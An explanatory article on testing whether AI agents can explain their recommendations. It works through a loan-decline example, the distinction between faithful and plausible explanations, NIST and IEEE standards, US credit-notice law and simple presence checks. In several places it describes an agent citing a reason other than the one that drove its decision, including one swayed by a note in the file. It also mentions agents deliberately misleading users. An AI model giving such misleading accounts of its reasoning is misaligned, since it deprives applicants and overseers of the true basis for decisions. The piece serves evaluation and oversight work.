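# Testing whether an AI agent can explain its recommendations

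## What is being tested, and the terms needed

An explanation-capability test asks an AI agent to give reasons for a recommendation and scores those reasons by a stated rule. The rule may be as weak as accepting any answer that isn't empty, or it may require the reasons to match what actually produced the recommendation. These tests come from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. They matter most where a wrong output can harm someone. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, lists finance, healthcare and law as fields in which a convincing but misleading explanation can damage trust and accountability.

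Suppose a loan applicant earns $3,000 a month and pays $1,440 of it, or 48%, towards existing debts. The lender's policy allows at most 40%. The credit file shows two missed payments in the past year, and the applicant has held the current job for eight months. The lender's AI agent reviews the application and recommends declining it. When a loan officer asks why, the agent replies in one sentence that the applicant's debt payments take up 48% of monthly income, which exceeds the policy limit of 40%.

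This is a good answer: it is short, its arithmetic is correct, and a real rule supports it. If a test records it as a pass, the result shows that the agent can produce a relevant sentence on request, but not whether the 48% affected the recommendation. A model that had declined the loan because the applicant had been in the job for only eight months could have written the same sentence.

### Agents and recommendations

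A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a language model inside software that lets it call tools (a database lookup, a calculator), read the results and choose a further step, usually several times before it finishes. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta for designing agents around their users, defines agents more broadly as systems that perceive the world and act on it towards a specified objective, and its examples include humanoid robots. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. If the harness in the loan case drops a page of the credit file, the explanation will go wrong even if the model works correctly.

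*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to show how agents differ from older systems. An ordinary credit-scoring model, for example, computes y = f(x), where x is the input figures and y is the score, so an explanation has one step to account for. An agent's run is a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a is the action it takes and o is what it observes as a result. In the loan example, a₀ might fetch the credit file and o₀ would be the file's contents. Then a₁ might look up the policy, and a later action might divide 1,440 by 3,000.

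An error at any of these steps can carry through to the end. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model check complete runs against a list of behavioural rules, without telling it which runs had succeeded. It found inconsistent state tracking 2.7 times as often in the failed runs. A loan agent has this fault if it reads $1,440 at one step and uses a different figure two steps later. An honest answer to "why decline?" would then have to include the step where the figure changed.

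A recommendation is a proposed decision that the recipient can still refuse, such as "decline" or "approve a smaller sum" for a loan application. Sending the refusal letter is an action, and reporting only the debt ratio proposes nothing. A tester can often check an action by its result. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the test is whether the database contains a reservation. A recommendation creates no such record. Both the recommendation and its explanation are text, so the tester needs something else to compare them with.

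### What people call the agent's explanation

At least three different texts go by that name. The sentence about the 48% ratio is a self-explanation, an account of a model's output written by the same model, in this case for the user. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, sorts explanations in natural language by the order in which the model produces answer and reasons. The loan agent's order is predict-then-explain:

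ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | x), then z ∼ p(z | x, ŷ)

The model samples its answer ŷ from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers given the input x, then samples its explanation z given both x and ŷ. By the time the loan officer asks why, "decline" is already in the text the model is continuing, and its task is to produce reasons that fit that answer.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The order is reversed:

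r ∼ p(r | x), then ŷ ∼ p(ŷ | x, r)

The agent writes the reasoning r before its answer and uses r as part of the input to that answer, so r could have influenced the recommendation. For the loan, r might be a page long, discussing the missed payments, dismissing them and returning to the ratio. But r is not necessarily the cause of the recommendation. Sun notes that a coherent chain of thought can still rationalise an answer after the fact, and Chaduvula and colleagues add that in an agent, a tool result or a memory update may drive the next action, whatever reasons are written in r. Papers differ on whether to count this reasoning as an explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) includes chains of thought among self-explanations, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats them separately from explanations addressed to the user. It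 is better for a tester to treat them separately, because they can give different reasons for the same recommendation.

The execution trace comes from the harness, which records a run's inputs, tool calls, results and actions in order. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* describes a trace as the end-to-end record of one run. Anthropic calls it a "transcript" and includes the model's reasoning, so a trace may contain a chain of thought, but logging the chain of thought proves only that the model wrote it. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Tracing*, says the record of each tool call holds the tool's name, its arguments, timing and status, and the result when available. These records can get long. OpenAI's worked example is a single 97-second turn with 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, which used 252,468 tokens, the small units of text that models process.

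No loan officer will read that, so somebody has to turn it into an account. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first splits the user's goal into small requirements. For each requirement, at each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats the matter as settled, whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support that, and whether anything returned from outside supports it. These three yes-or-no values give eight combinations, each with its own label. Suppose one requirement is to establish whether the applicant has missed any payments. If the agent proceeds as though it knows, and its only support is a credit file that a tool returned, the label is "externally grounded". If it proceeds the same way with no support anywhere in the trace, the label is "ungrounded". A language model then writes the account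 and may use only the labelled report.

The stages appear to be worth the extra work. Vineis and colleagues had people annotate 32 traces by hand, then compared the machine-made reports with those annotations under a strict matching rule. The staged reports recovered about 82% of what the annotators had recorded. The same model, told to fill in the same form in one go, recovered about 6%. The sample is small and covers only question-answering tasks, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

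An account built from the trace is still incomplete. Vineis and colleagues state that their method does not judge whether the agent's final answer is right and cannot explain anything the software failed to log. In the loan example, the trace can show that the agent fetched the debt figure, the missed payments and the employment date, but not how much each counted inside the model when it produced the word "decline". Seeing that directly would require inspecting the neural network itself, which D'Oro and colleagues place at the top of their three tiers of transparency. An explanation-capability test concerns the middle tier, an agent that can put its rationale into words. The bottom tier is an agent that only exposes its code and prompts.

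### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often run together. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. (NIST, the US standards institute, calls faithfulness "explanation accuracy".)

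Suppose the agent recommended "decline" because the applicant had been in the job for only eight months, and would have done so at any debt ratio. Suppose also that the lender's policy has no rule about time in a job. The sentence about the 48% is then plausible but not faithful. Its figures are correct and the officer has no reason to doubt it, but it misstates the cause. If the agent cited the eight months instead, its explanation would be faithful, but an officer who knows the policy would think it was a mistake. That explanation would still be much more useful, because it reveals that the agent used a criterion the lender never adopted.

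Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. The loan officer is in much the same position, since an obviously bad explanation would at least prompt a second look.

Showing that explanations improve people's decisions does not show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, because anyone who could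 tell by reading an explanation whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

That argument is stronger for a single prediction than for an agent. If the agent claims to have weighed the missed payments, but they appear nowhere in its trace, a reader can reject the claim without knowing how the network works inside. Confirming a claim is harder, because the model may have ignored the missed payments even if they appear in the trace.

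Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out information about how the output was produced, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. If the debt ratio and the short time in the job both pushed the loan agent towards "decline", the sentence about the ratio is partly faithful, and how much the omission matters depends on who is relying on the explanation. Researchers disagree about how faithful self-explanations usually are. Herrewijnen and colleagues call them highly plausible and questionably faithful, whereas *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the explanations from every model it examined helped other models to predict that model's behaviour, so the explanations almost certainly carried some information about it.

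### Right advice and right reasons

In the loan case, a recommendation is correct if it follows from the lender's policy and the true figures, so the correct recommendation is "decline". An explanation is faithful if it gives what actually led the agent to its recommendation. A correct or incorrect recommendation can come with either a faithful or an unfaithful explanation.

| | Explanation gives the real reason | Explanation gives another reason |
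|---|---|---|
| **Correct recommendation (decline)** | The debt ratio of 48% leads the agent to decline, and it cites the ratio. | The eight months in the job lead the agent to decline, and it cites the ratio. |
| **Wrong recommendation (approve)** | The agent misreads the debt payments as $1,040, works out a ratio of about 35% and approves, citing 35%. | A note in the file that a manager favours the loan leads the agent to approve, and it cites the applicant's income. |

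The agent that misread the payments gave wrong advice, and its explanation contains a false number, but the explanation is faithful and leads a developer straight to the fault. A test that marked down every explanation attached to a wrong recommendation would discard that information. Jacovi and Goldberg object to such scoring on principle, because people need to be able to interpret a model's wrong outputs as much as its right ones.

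The refusal that rests on time in the job but cites the ratio is harder to catch than either approval, because its advice and figures are both right. It does its harm later, when an applicant has debts at 30% of income and the same eight months in the job, and the agent again recommends declining, this time against the policy. An officer may well accept the approval prompted by the manager's note. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong.

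Developers test explanations before release, and again when they move an agent to a new model, to find faults like these before users do. Auditors, whether they work inside the firm or for a regulator, want to know if an applicant who was denied a loan could understand the decision and contest it. Herrewijnen and colleagues expect self-explanations to help with this, but not on their own when the stakes are high and no human is watching. A buyer, here the lender, has to decide before signing whether its loan officers can work from the agent's explanations.

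## Deciding what the explanation must achieve

A tester needs to decide who will use the explanation, and what for, before writing a pass rule. At least four people might ask the loan agent why it recommended declining, and its one sentence about the 48% ratio is more useful to some of them than to others.

The applicant wants to know what to correct or contest. On an income of $3,000 the policy allows debt payments of $1,200, so the applicant learns from the explanation that payments must fall by $240 a month. If the agent actually based the refusal on the applicant having been in the job only eight months, the applicant could clear a debt, apply again next month and be refused again. The loan officer has a few minutes to accept or reject the recommendation and needs figures and a rule that are quick to check. A developer looking for a fault needs much more, including which tools the agent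 called, what they returned and where a number changed. An auditor wants to know whether the reasons the lender gave for thousands of refusals were its actual reasons.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for NIST, distinguishes the purpose of an explanation from its style, meaning its level of detail, its format and how far the reader can question the system. One of its examples is the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" The alert leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, which suits people who need to reach a shelter. An engineer debugging a system may need pages about its internal steps. A test that scored both explanations for completeness would mark down the alert for omitting the forecasters' reasons, even though the omission makes it effective.

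In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its output, with the person asking follow-up questions and the system asking its own. A loan officer can now have that conversation with any agent built on a language model, so the tester also has to decide whether the pass rule covers the first answer or the whole exchange.

### NIST's four principles

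The report, NIST IR 8312, sets out four principles for systems meant to be explainable. The first, Explanation, requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. Phillips and colleagues state that this principle is "independent of whether the explanation is correct, informative, or intelligible". They kept it broad because explanations take many forms. "The agent recommends declining because of information in the file" would satisfy it. So a presence check, which passes any explanation that isn't empty, is a fair test of the first principle, but it can't test the other three.

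The second principle, Meaningful, holds if the intended recipient understands the explanation. That depends on what the recipient already knows, which changes with experience of the system. A loan officer knows the term "debt-to-income ratio", but an applicant may not. An officer may also want more explanation in the first week than after a year. A score for understanding is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester says who the readers were.

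The third principle, Explanation Accuracy, requires explanations to be faithful. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Phillips and colleagues accept that a readable explanation leaves things out, and they want accuracy measures to allow for these omissions. In their example, a professor of neuroscience explains the same finding differently to a colleague, an undergraduate and a friend.

A workable limit on what an explanation can leave out seems to be whether the missing detail would change what the reader does. The loan agent can leave out its division of 1,440 by 3,000, because no reader would act differently for knowing about it. But if the applicant's eight months in the job led to the refusal, the explanation must include them, since both the applicant and the officer would act differently if they knew.

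Some of the difficulty is avoidable. Phillips and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that people making high-stakes decisions should avoid models they can't interpret, unless no interpretable model is as accurate. One line of ordinary code can compare 48% with 40%. If the lender uses code instead of the language model to apply that rule, the rule itself is an accurate explanation of that step, and there is less to test.

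The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, requires a system to identify cases that it was not built for or can't answer reliably. The report's example is a program that classifies birds. It should report that it found no bird in a picture of an apple, and that a blurred picture of a bird is too poor to name the species. For the loan agent, the equivalent cases might be an application from a company, which it wasn't built to handle, and a credit file with a missing page. If the agent says, "I can't make a recommendation, because the second page of the credit file is missing," it gives both an answer and an explanation. A tester who uses only complete, ordinary applications won't find out whether the agent can do this.

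Phillips and colleagues also warn that many explanations, taken together, can reveal how a proprietary system works. A lender therefore has a commercial reason to tell applicants less than it tells its own developers, and a reason to write a separate pass rule for each group.

### The IEEE standard and its present-or-not test

The IEEE, an engineering body that publishes technical standards, has a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues described the draft in *IEEE P7001* in July 2021. The draft covers robots and software-only systems, and they give loan recommendation systems as an example of the latter.

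The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must not be false or deceptive. It must be relevant to the causes of the action or decision, and its form and level of abstraction must be meaningful to the person receiving it. If the eight months in the job caused the refusal, the sentence about the 48% does not meet this definition, because it is not relevant to the cause.

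The draft then turns the definition into levels from 0 to 5, with a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of these scales, as they apply to robots.

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user manual | A recording of the situation around the robot |
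| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | The log includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

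Only the investigators' levels build on one another, so a designer may offer end users the simulation without the manual. Level 4 for end users is also useful to a tester, because it produces predictions that can be checked. An officer could ask the loan agent what it would recommend if the debt payments were $1,150, or about 38% of income. The tester can then submit that application and compare the agent's recommendation with its prediction.

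At every level, the assessor gives a yes or no verdict on whether the required property is demonstrably present. That verdict can differ from what the definition requires. Level 3, for example, calls for a function that explains the robot's previous action to the user. An assessor who presses the button and reads a sensible sentence may well record the property as present, but the definition also requires the explanation to be honest and relevant to the causes, which the assessor can't determine by pressing the button.

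The gap mattered less in 2021. Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics, and an engineer who built an explanation function for a robot with hand-written rules would usually have had to connect it to those rules. The function's presence was therefore some evidence that its explanations were honest. It is much weaker evidence now, because a language model will answer both questions fluently without any such connection. It is sensible to count an explanation function as "present" only if it meets the whole definition, which requires its explanations to be honest and relevant to the causes. The verdict can still be yes or no, but the assessor needs more evidence to reach it.

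A system meets the draft standard if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual would be enough to make the loan agent compliant. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want assessors to report the level for each group. They also report that people working on the draft disagreed over whether a plain log is enough or whether users need an explanation, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors. The drafters sometimes found it hard to foresee what a group would want transparency for, which made it hard to decide what to require or how to measure it.

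In one of their worked examples, an imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner, they record that the robot does not need the two question-answering functions because it has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds already indicate. A lender that decides not to offer applicants "what if" answers should also record its reason, so that an auditor can challenge it.

IEEE (2022) lists the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, as active. IEEE's board approved the text on 8 December 2021, and IEEE published it on 4 March 2022. The levels above come from the draft, so anyone who wants to claim compliance needs to use the published text.

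### Requirements written for AI agents

Unlike the NIST report and the IEEE draft, *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was written with language-model agents in mind. Its method for reviewing an agent's design states each requirement as a scenario that ends in a measure. In the transparency scenario, a user or an outside auditor asks how the agent produced a result. The agent should disclose that an AI produced it and explain, in terms people can understand, how it interpreted the goal, what it planned, which knowledge it retrieved, which tools it chose and how it carried out the work.

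That is a long list, but the measures attached to it cover only the percentage of users who can understand the explanation and the time the agent takes to deliver it. Neither checks whether the explanation is true, so a false one would score perfectly if it were clear and fast.

Lu and colleagues applied the method to Luna, an assistant that gives tax professionals recommendations based on Australian tax law. The transparency requirement became stricter for Luna. As design targets, at least 95% of users must understand the explanation, and at least 95% of its references must be correct. The explanation must also list the legal sources and name the version of the language model, so that someone can later check whether the model caused an error. The study was a qualitative review of Luna's architecture, and it led the team to add the list of sources and the model version to the answer template.

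Checking references is better than checking whether users understand, but it has two weaknesses. A reference can be correct even if it played no part in the recommendation, as could be the case with the loan agent's reference to the 40% limit. And a 5% allowance for wrong references may suit a tax professional who looks up the ruling before advising a client, but an applicant who receives a refusal letter can't catch the error that way.

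Lu and colleagues treat the ability to contest a result as a separate requirement, measured by how long disputes take to resolve and what share lead to a meaningful correction. For Luna, the target is to review and resolve every contested case within 48 hours. The share of disputes that lead to a correction can also help assess the explanations. If applicants contest many refusals and reviewers rarely change any, the explanations may be sound, or they may be leading applicants to contest the wrong thing.

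In Meta's ADEPTS framework, D'Oro and colleagues set out a broader principle that an agent should expose its inputs, reasoning, plans and past actions at a depth suited to informing oversight and building trust. These two aims can conflict, because a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation builds trust and weakens oversight. At their middle tier, an agent can verbalise its rationale, for example through a faithful chain of thought, but they set no threshold for faithfulness and leave the benchmarks to others. The tiers are cumulative, so the same agent should also expose its code and system prompts (the standing instructions that its developers give the model), which would be useful to a developer but not to a loan applicant.

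### Legal duties to give reasons

For some lenders, the law sets part of the pass rule. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's statement of reasons for refusing credit must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes two kinds of statement that the regulation treats as insufficient, namely that the refusal was based on the lender's internal standards or policies, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "Your application does not meet our lending policy" would therefore pass a presence check but fail Regulation B, even though it is clear and, in the loan case, true.

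The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not omit any factor that was a principal reason, and it must disclose the actual reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear. The Bureau's example is the age of the applicant's car. If the lender refused the applicant because of the eight months in the job, a notice that gives only the debt ratio is wrong, even if that reason fits the policy.

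The Bureau has strict rules about which factors the notice contains, but it leaves almost everything else to the lender. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. By the same reasoning, "length of employment" would satisfy the rule in the loan case, even though the applicant would still have to guess what was wrong with it. The Bureau doesn't set the number of reasons either, though it thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The notice can't just say that the lender used a credit report. If missed payments in the report led to the refusal, the notice has to name them.

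The Bureau describes acceptable ways to identify the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 12 points for debt ratio, where the average is 30, and 20 points for time in the job, where the average is 25. The shortfalls are 18 and 5, so debt ratio comes first. A language model doesn't award points for each factor, so a lender that relies on one needs another way to find out which factors mattered.

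When the decision rests on an officer's judgement, the lender must still give the applicant reasons, and they must relate to the factors that the officer actually reviewed. If the officer reads the file and refuses because of the missed payments, the agent's sentence about the ratio is the wrong source for the notice, even if it describes the agent's reasons perfectly. A lender that copies the agent's explanation into its letters assumes that the officer and the agent had the same reasons.

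Lenders can no longer cite the 2022 circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms as current guidance. The CFPB withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same notices (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Withdrawing a circular doesn't repeal the underlying regulation, Regulation B, but the Bureau has since amended that too, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists three principal changes (to disparate-impact liability, the discouragement of applicants, and for-profit special purpose credit programs), none of which concerns the duty to give specific reasons.

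European law supports a similar conclusion. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. Article 86 of the EU AI Act provides for a right to clear and meaningful explanations of certain decisions that rest on high-risk AI systems. The explanation has to cover the main elements of the decision and the role the AI system played in it. The loan agent's sentence doesn't mention that an AI system was involved, so it doesn't explain the system's role.

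### Built to specification, or useful

A lender could meet every requirement described so far and still have explanations that help nobody. *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarises a review of research papers on recommendation systems, a type of AI that often comes with explanations. Researchers evaluated their claims of explainability using various combinations of case studies, comparisons between systems, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. They more often tested whether a system matched their own specification than whether it worked as intended in the real world.

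Winfield and colleagues express the same distinction as two questions, "is this system right?" and "is this the right system?" Counting the factors in the loan agent's explanation helps answer the first. Answering the second requires something like a trial that tests whether officers who see the explanation catch more of the agent's mistakes than officers who don't.

CSET also found that papers describe explainability in different ways and don't clearly separate it from interpretability. It cautions that more work is needed to see whether these findings hold in other research areas, but buyers can still act on them. Two vendors may both advertise an explainable loan agent after measuring different things, so the lender should ask each vendor what rule it used to decide that an explanation passed.

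### Criteria for the loan case

arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software, has a worked example of such rules for an AI-assisted lending system. Each criterion comes with a threshold, a source of evidence and a schedule. The explanation to the applicant must list the top three factors in plain language, in no more than 150 words. Every factor must match data on record at the time of the decision. Every reason for a refusal must correspond to an approved reason code. If the system can't support a factor from the record, it may not issue a final decision and must send the application to a person. Finally, auditors sample at least 500 decisions a month. At least 98% of the explanations must be both understandable and fully supported, and no refusal may rest on an unsupported critical reason.

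These are good rules to copy because two people applying them should mostly reach the same verdict. The fourth is especially useful because it specifies what the system must do when an explanation fails. But the sentence about the 48% could satisfy every rule even if the recommendation was actually based on the eight months.

Asking for "up to three" factors is also safer than asking for exactly three. The loan file contains three unfavourable facts, so an agent can always give three factors by listing the ratio, the missed payments and the time in the job. If only one of them led to the refusal, the reader can't tell which one from the list.

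The table below adapts the model to the loan agent. The 150-word limit comes from arc42, and Lu and colleagues set the 95% and 48-hour figures for Luna. A lender would have to justify its own numbers.

| What the explanation must achieve | Who needs it most | The loan agent passes if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | Everyone | Every recommendation comes with at least one stated reason. | Automatic check of the output |
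| Get the facts right | Loan officer | Every figure and event matches the record: $3,000, $1,440, 48%, the 40% limit, two missed payments, eight months. | Comparison with the execution trace |
| Be specific | Applicant | It names up to three factors, such as debt payments relative to income. "Lender's policy" alone fails. | Comparison with approved reasons |
| Make sense to its reader | Applicant | It takes no more than 150 words, and 95% of test readers can say what counted against the applicant. | Trial with readers |
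| Give the real reasons | Applicant, auditor | It includes every principal factor behind the refusal, even time in the job, and no factor that played no part. | Changed copies of the application |
| Predict other cases | Loan officer, developer | Asked about payments of $1,150, the agent gives the same answer as when it receives that application. | A second application |
| Admit its limits | Loan officer | With a page of the credit file missing, the agent names the gap and refers the case to a person. | Incomplete applications |
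| Lead back to the source | Developer, auditor | Each reason points to the step that supplied it, and the record shows the model version. | Execution trace |
| Disclose the AI's part | Applicant | The letter states that an AI agent made a recommendation and what the officer did with it. | Review of letters |
| Allow a challenge | Applicant | A person reviews and resolves every contested refusal within 48 hours. | Log of disputes |
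| Improve decisions | Lender | Officers who see the explanation catch more wrong recommendations than officers who don't. | Trial with known errors |

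## Checking that an explanation is present

The cheapest criterion to check in the loan case is that every recommendation comes with at least one stated reason. A few lines of code are enough. Here is an invented minimal version, in pseudocode:

```
case  = load_case("loan_application")
agent = start_new_session()

first = agent.ask(case, "What do you recommend?")
assert first.recommendation in ["approve", "decline", "refer"]

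second = agent.ask("What are the reasons for your recommendation?")
assert "explanation" in second
assert second.explanation is text
assert second.explanation.strip() != ""
```

Each "assert" line stops the test and reports a failure if the condition after it is false. The test loads the applicant's file and opens a new session so nothing from an earlier test can affect the answer. It then submits the case and confirms that a recommendation came back. "Refer" is on the list because the agent should hand the case to a person if a page of the credit file is missing.

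The last three lines check that the explanation field exists, that it holds text, and that something remains after "strip" removes the spaces and line breaks at either end. The check requires text because some programs turn a missing value into the word "None" or "null", which would pass a test that only rejects empty values.

Those three lines don't refer to the loan, the file or the recommendation. They would work just as well on an agent that recommends films, so the check is easy to reuse but examines little.

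One run isn't enough, because a language model samples its output and can omit the explanation in one run but not the next. If the agent omits it in 2% of runs, a single run has a 98% chance of missing the fault. The chance that n independent runs all include the explanation is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 149, so a tester needs about 150 runs to find a fault this rare. The runs should preferably use different applications, since the agent may omit the explanation only in certain cases, such as when the credit file is very long.

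### Published versions of the check

The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), suggests entering various test data into a system and checking whether it displays the rationale for its output. This check applies only to systems with a function for displaying the rationale, so an agent without one doesn't fail.

J-AISI revised the guide in July 2026 in response to the spread of AI agents. For agents, J-AISI now also asks whether the evaluator can obtain the chain of thought. Like the check for an explanation, this tests only whether a text is present. J-AISI also added a more demanding check of whether the system can detect information that is lost or made up as work passes from step to step, and then stop, try again or call in a person.

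J-AISI says the purpose of explainability is to let users judge whether an output is accurate. It also lists the risk that an agent will deliberately mislead its users with false answers. Checking that a rationale appears on the screen does little to reduce that risk, because an agent can also display a rationale for a false answer.

Software testers use similar definitions. Ministry of Testing's glossary entry *Explainability testing* defines the technique as checking whether a language model can explain how it reached an answer, either by giving its logic or by naming its sources. According to the entry, passing gives users transparency and trust. But a test that accepts any explanation gives users no good reason to trust an agent more, though they may well do so once it explains itself.

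OWASP, a software security foundation, has a broader test in its AI Testing Guide. The summary by mastepanoski in *owasp-ai-testing* lists five steps. The tester requests an explanation, assesses its quality and faithfulness, compares it with the model's behaviour, considers whether non-technical users can follow it, and looks for an audit trail. The presence check is better placed here, as the first step, because it supplies the text for the others.

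A developer writing on DZone, a site for programmers, describes an agent that was asked to read a file of meeting notes and summarise it in one line. The test required only that the reply not be blank. The agent never opened the file, but it guessed a plausible summary from the wording of the request and passed. This test checked a reply rather than an explanation, but a loan agent that never fetched the credit file could pass a similar check on its explanation.

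### Ways of asking

In the minimal test, the agent makes a recommendation, is then asked for its reasons in the same conversation, and must return them in a named field. Explanations collected in other ways would pass the same check, but they would be evidence of different things.

An agent's written reasons can affect its recommendation only if it writes them first, as with a chain of thought. Any reasons it adds afterwards can only justify a recommendation it has already made. This applies even when both are in one reply, because a model writes its output in order. A developer who puts the recommendation field above the explanation field is therefore asking for reasons afterwards, perhaps without meaning to.

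If the model writes a chain of thought before its reply, reasons placed before the recommendation are weaker evidence than they seem. The model may choose "decline" in its chain of thought, then write both the reasons and the recommendation to fit that choice.

Asking for reasons first can also change the recommendation. If the lender's live agent recommends first and explains later, a test that reverses the order examines a procedure the lender doesn't use. The tester can measure the effect by submitting a few hundred applications both ways and comparing the recommendations.

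Asking for an explanation afterwards doesn't change the recommendation, but the wording of the question still affects the answer. "Why did you recommend declining?" is open-ended, whereas "Which policy rule does this application break?" steers the agent towards citing the 48%, even if the eight months in the job led to the refusal.

Software has difficulty finding an explanation in free text. For example, the reply "I'm sorry, I can't discuss individual applications" isn't empty, but it gives no reasons for the recommendation. A named field gives the explanation a fixed location that software can check. But it also makes the model more likely to write something there, so the contents may reflect the format more than the decision.

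DecisionRules' *Explainable AI*, a vendor's documentation, describes a more elaborate format. When a customer switches the feature on, the platform adds an explanation with four fields to every response:

- a score from 0 to 1 for the model's overall confidence in its output
- a paragraph on how the model arrived at the output
- the exact phrases from the input that it used
- warnings about values that it had to estimate or infer

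DecisionRules claims that the four fields together give "a full picture of how the model arrived at its output". This claim is too strong, because the model fills in all four fields itself. Dividing a self-explanation into four parts doesn't make it more faithful, although exact quotations are easier to check than a paragraph.

Each field needs its own rule for whether it can be empty. In the DecisionRules format, the list of phrases can be empty if the model can't identify a clear source, and the list of warnings is empty when the model is fully confident. A test that required something in every field would fail those fully confident answers, and developers might then have the model invent warnings to pass the test.

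In the same conversation, the model can draw on the application, the tool results and its own earlier replies. The tester should find out whether the harness also keeps the model's chain of thought in context, because without it the model has to reconstruct its earlier reasoning.

In a fresh conversation, the model has only what the tester supplies. If the tester supplies only the loan file and the word "decline", the model's answer is evidence of which reasons it treats as suitable for refusing such an applicant, not a record of what happened in the original session. If the tester supplies the execution trace, the model can write an account like those that Vineis and colleagues produce, but that doesn't test whether the agent can explain itself.

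The best default is to test the loan agent in the setup the loan officer will use. If the officer reads a sentence in a box next to the recommendation, the tester should check that box and record the order and wording of the request with the result.

### What the check catches

A presence check is good at finding software faults that leave the officer without an explanation. A developer might rename the field from "explanation" to "rationale" while the officer's screen still uses the old name, so the screen shows an empty box. The agent might write so much about the credit file that it reaches its output limit before it gets to the reasons. A safety filter might block the answer and return nothing. The check finds all of these faults immediately.

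It also finds steps that never return reasons. A lender might have code that declines any application with no income, without passing it to the language model or attaching an explanation. DecisionRules advises customers not to switch its explanations on by default for every rule, because the extra text makes each call slower and more expensive. A lender that follows this advice will have some rules that return no explanation. The tester needs at least one application for every route through the system to find these gaps, and the ordinary loan case covers only one route.

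The check catches only some refusals and cut-off answers. It passes a refusal written in the explanation field, and it passes a sentence that breaks off at "The applicant's debt payments take up". Model providers commonly return a code that shows why the output ended, and checking that code detects cut-off answers more reliably than checking whether the field contains text.

The check is quick and cheap to run, needs no human reader or second model, and always gives the same result on the same text. This makes it a good regression test, which developers rerun after every change to see whether anything has stopped working. If every reply contained an explanation last week but only 94% do after a change of model, the developers know that something broke and have a good idea where to look.

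### Five answers to the same question

Suppose the loan agent recommended declining because the applicant had been in the job for only eight months, and the tester knows this. The table shows whether each of five invented explanations passes the non-empty rule and two common additions, a minimum length and a list of required keywords.

| Explanation | Not empty | At least 15 words | Mentions debt, income or missed payments |
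|---|---|---|---|
| Five blank spaces | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "Because of our analysis." | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "We recommend declining this application because, after a full review, we found that it does not merit approval." | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "The applicant's debt payments take up 55% of monthly income, and the credit file shows four missed payments in the past year." (From another applicant's file) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
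| "The applicant has been in this job for only eight months." (True account) | Pass | Fail | Fail |

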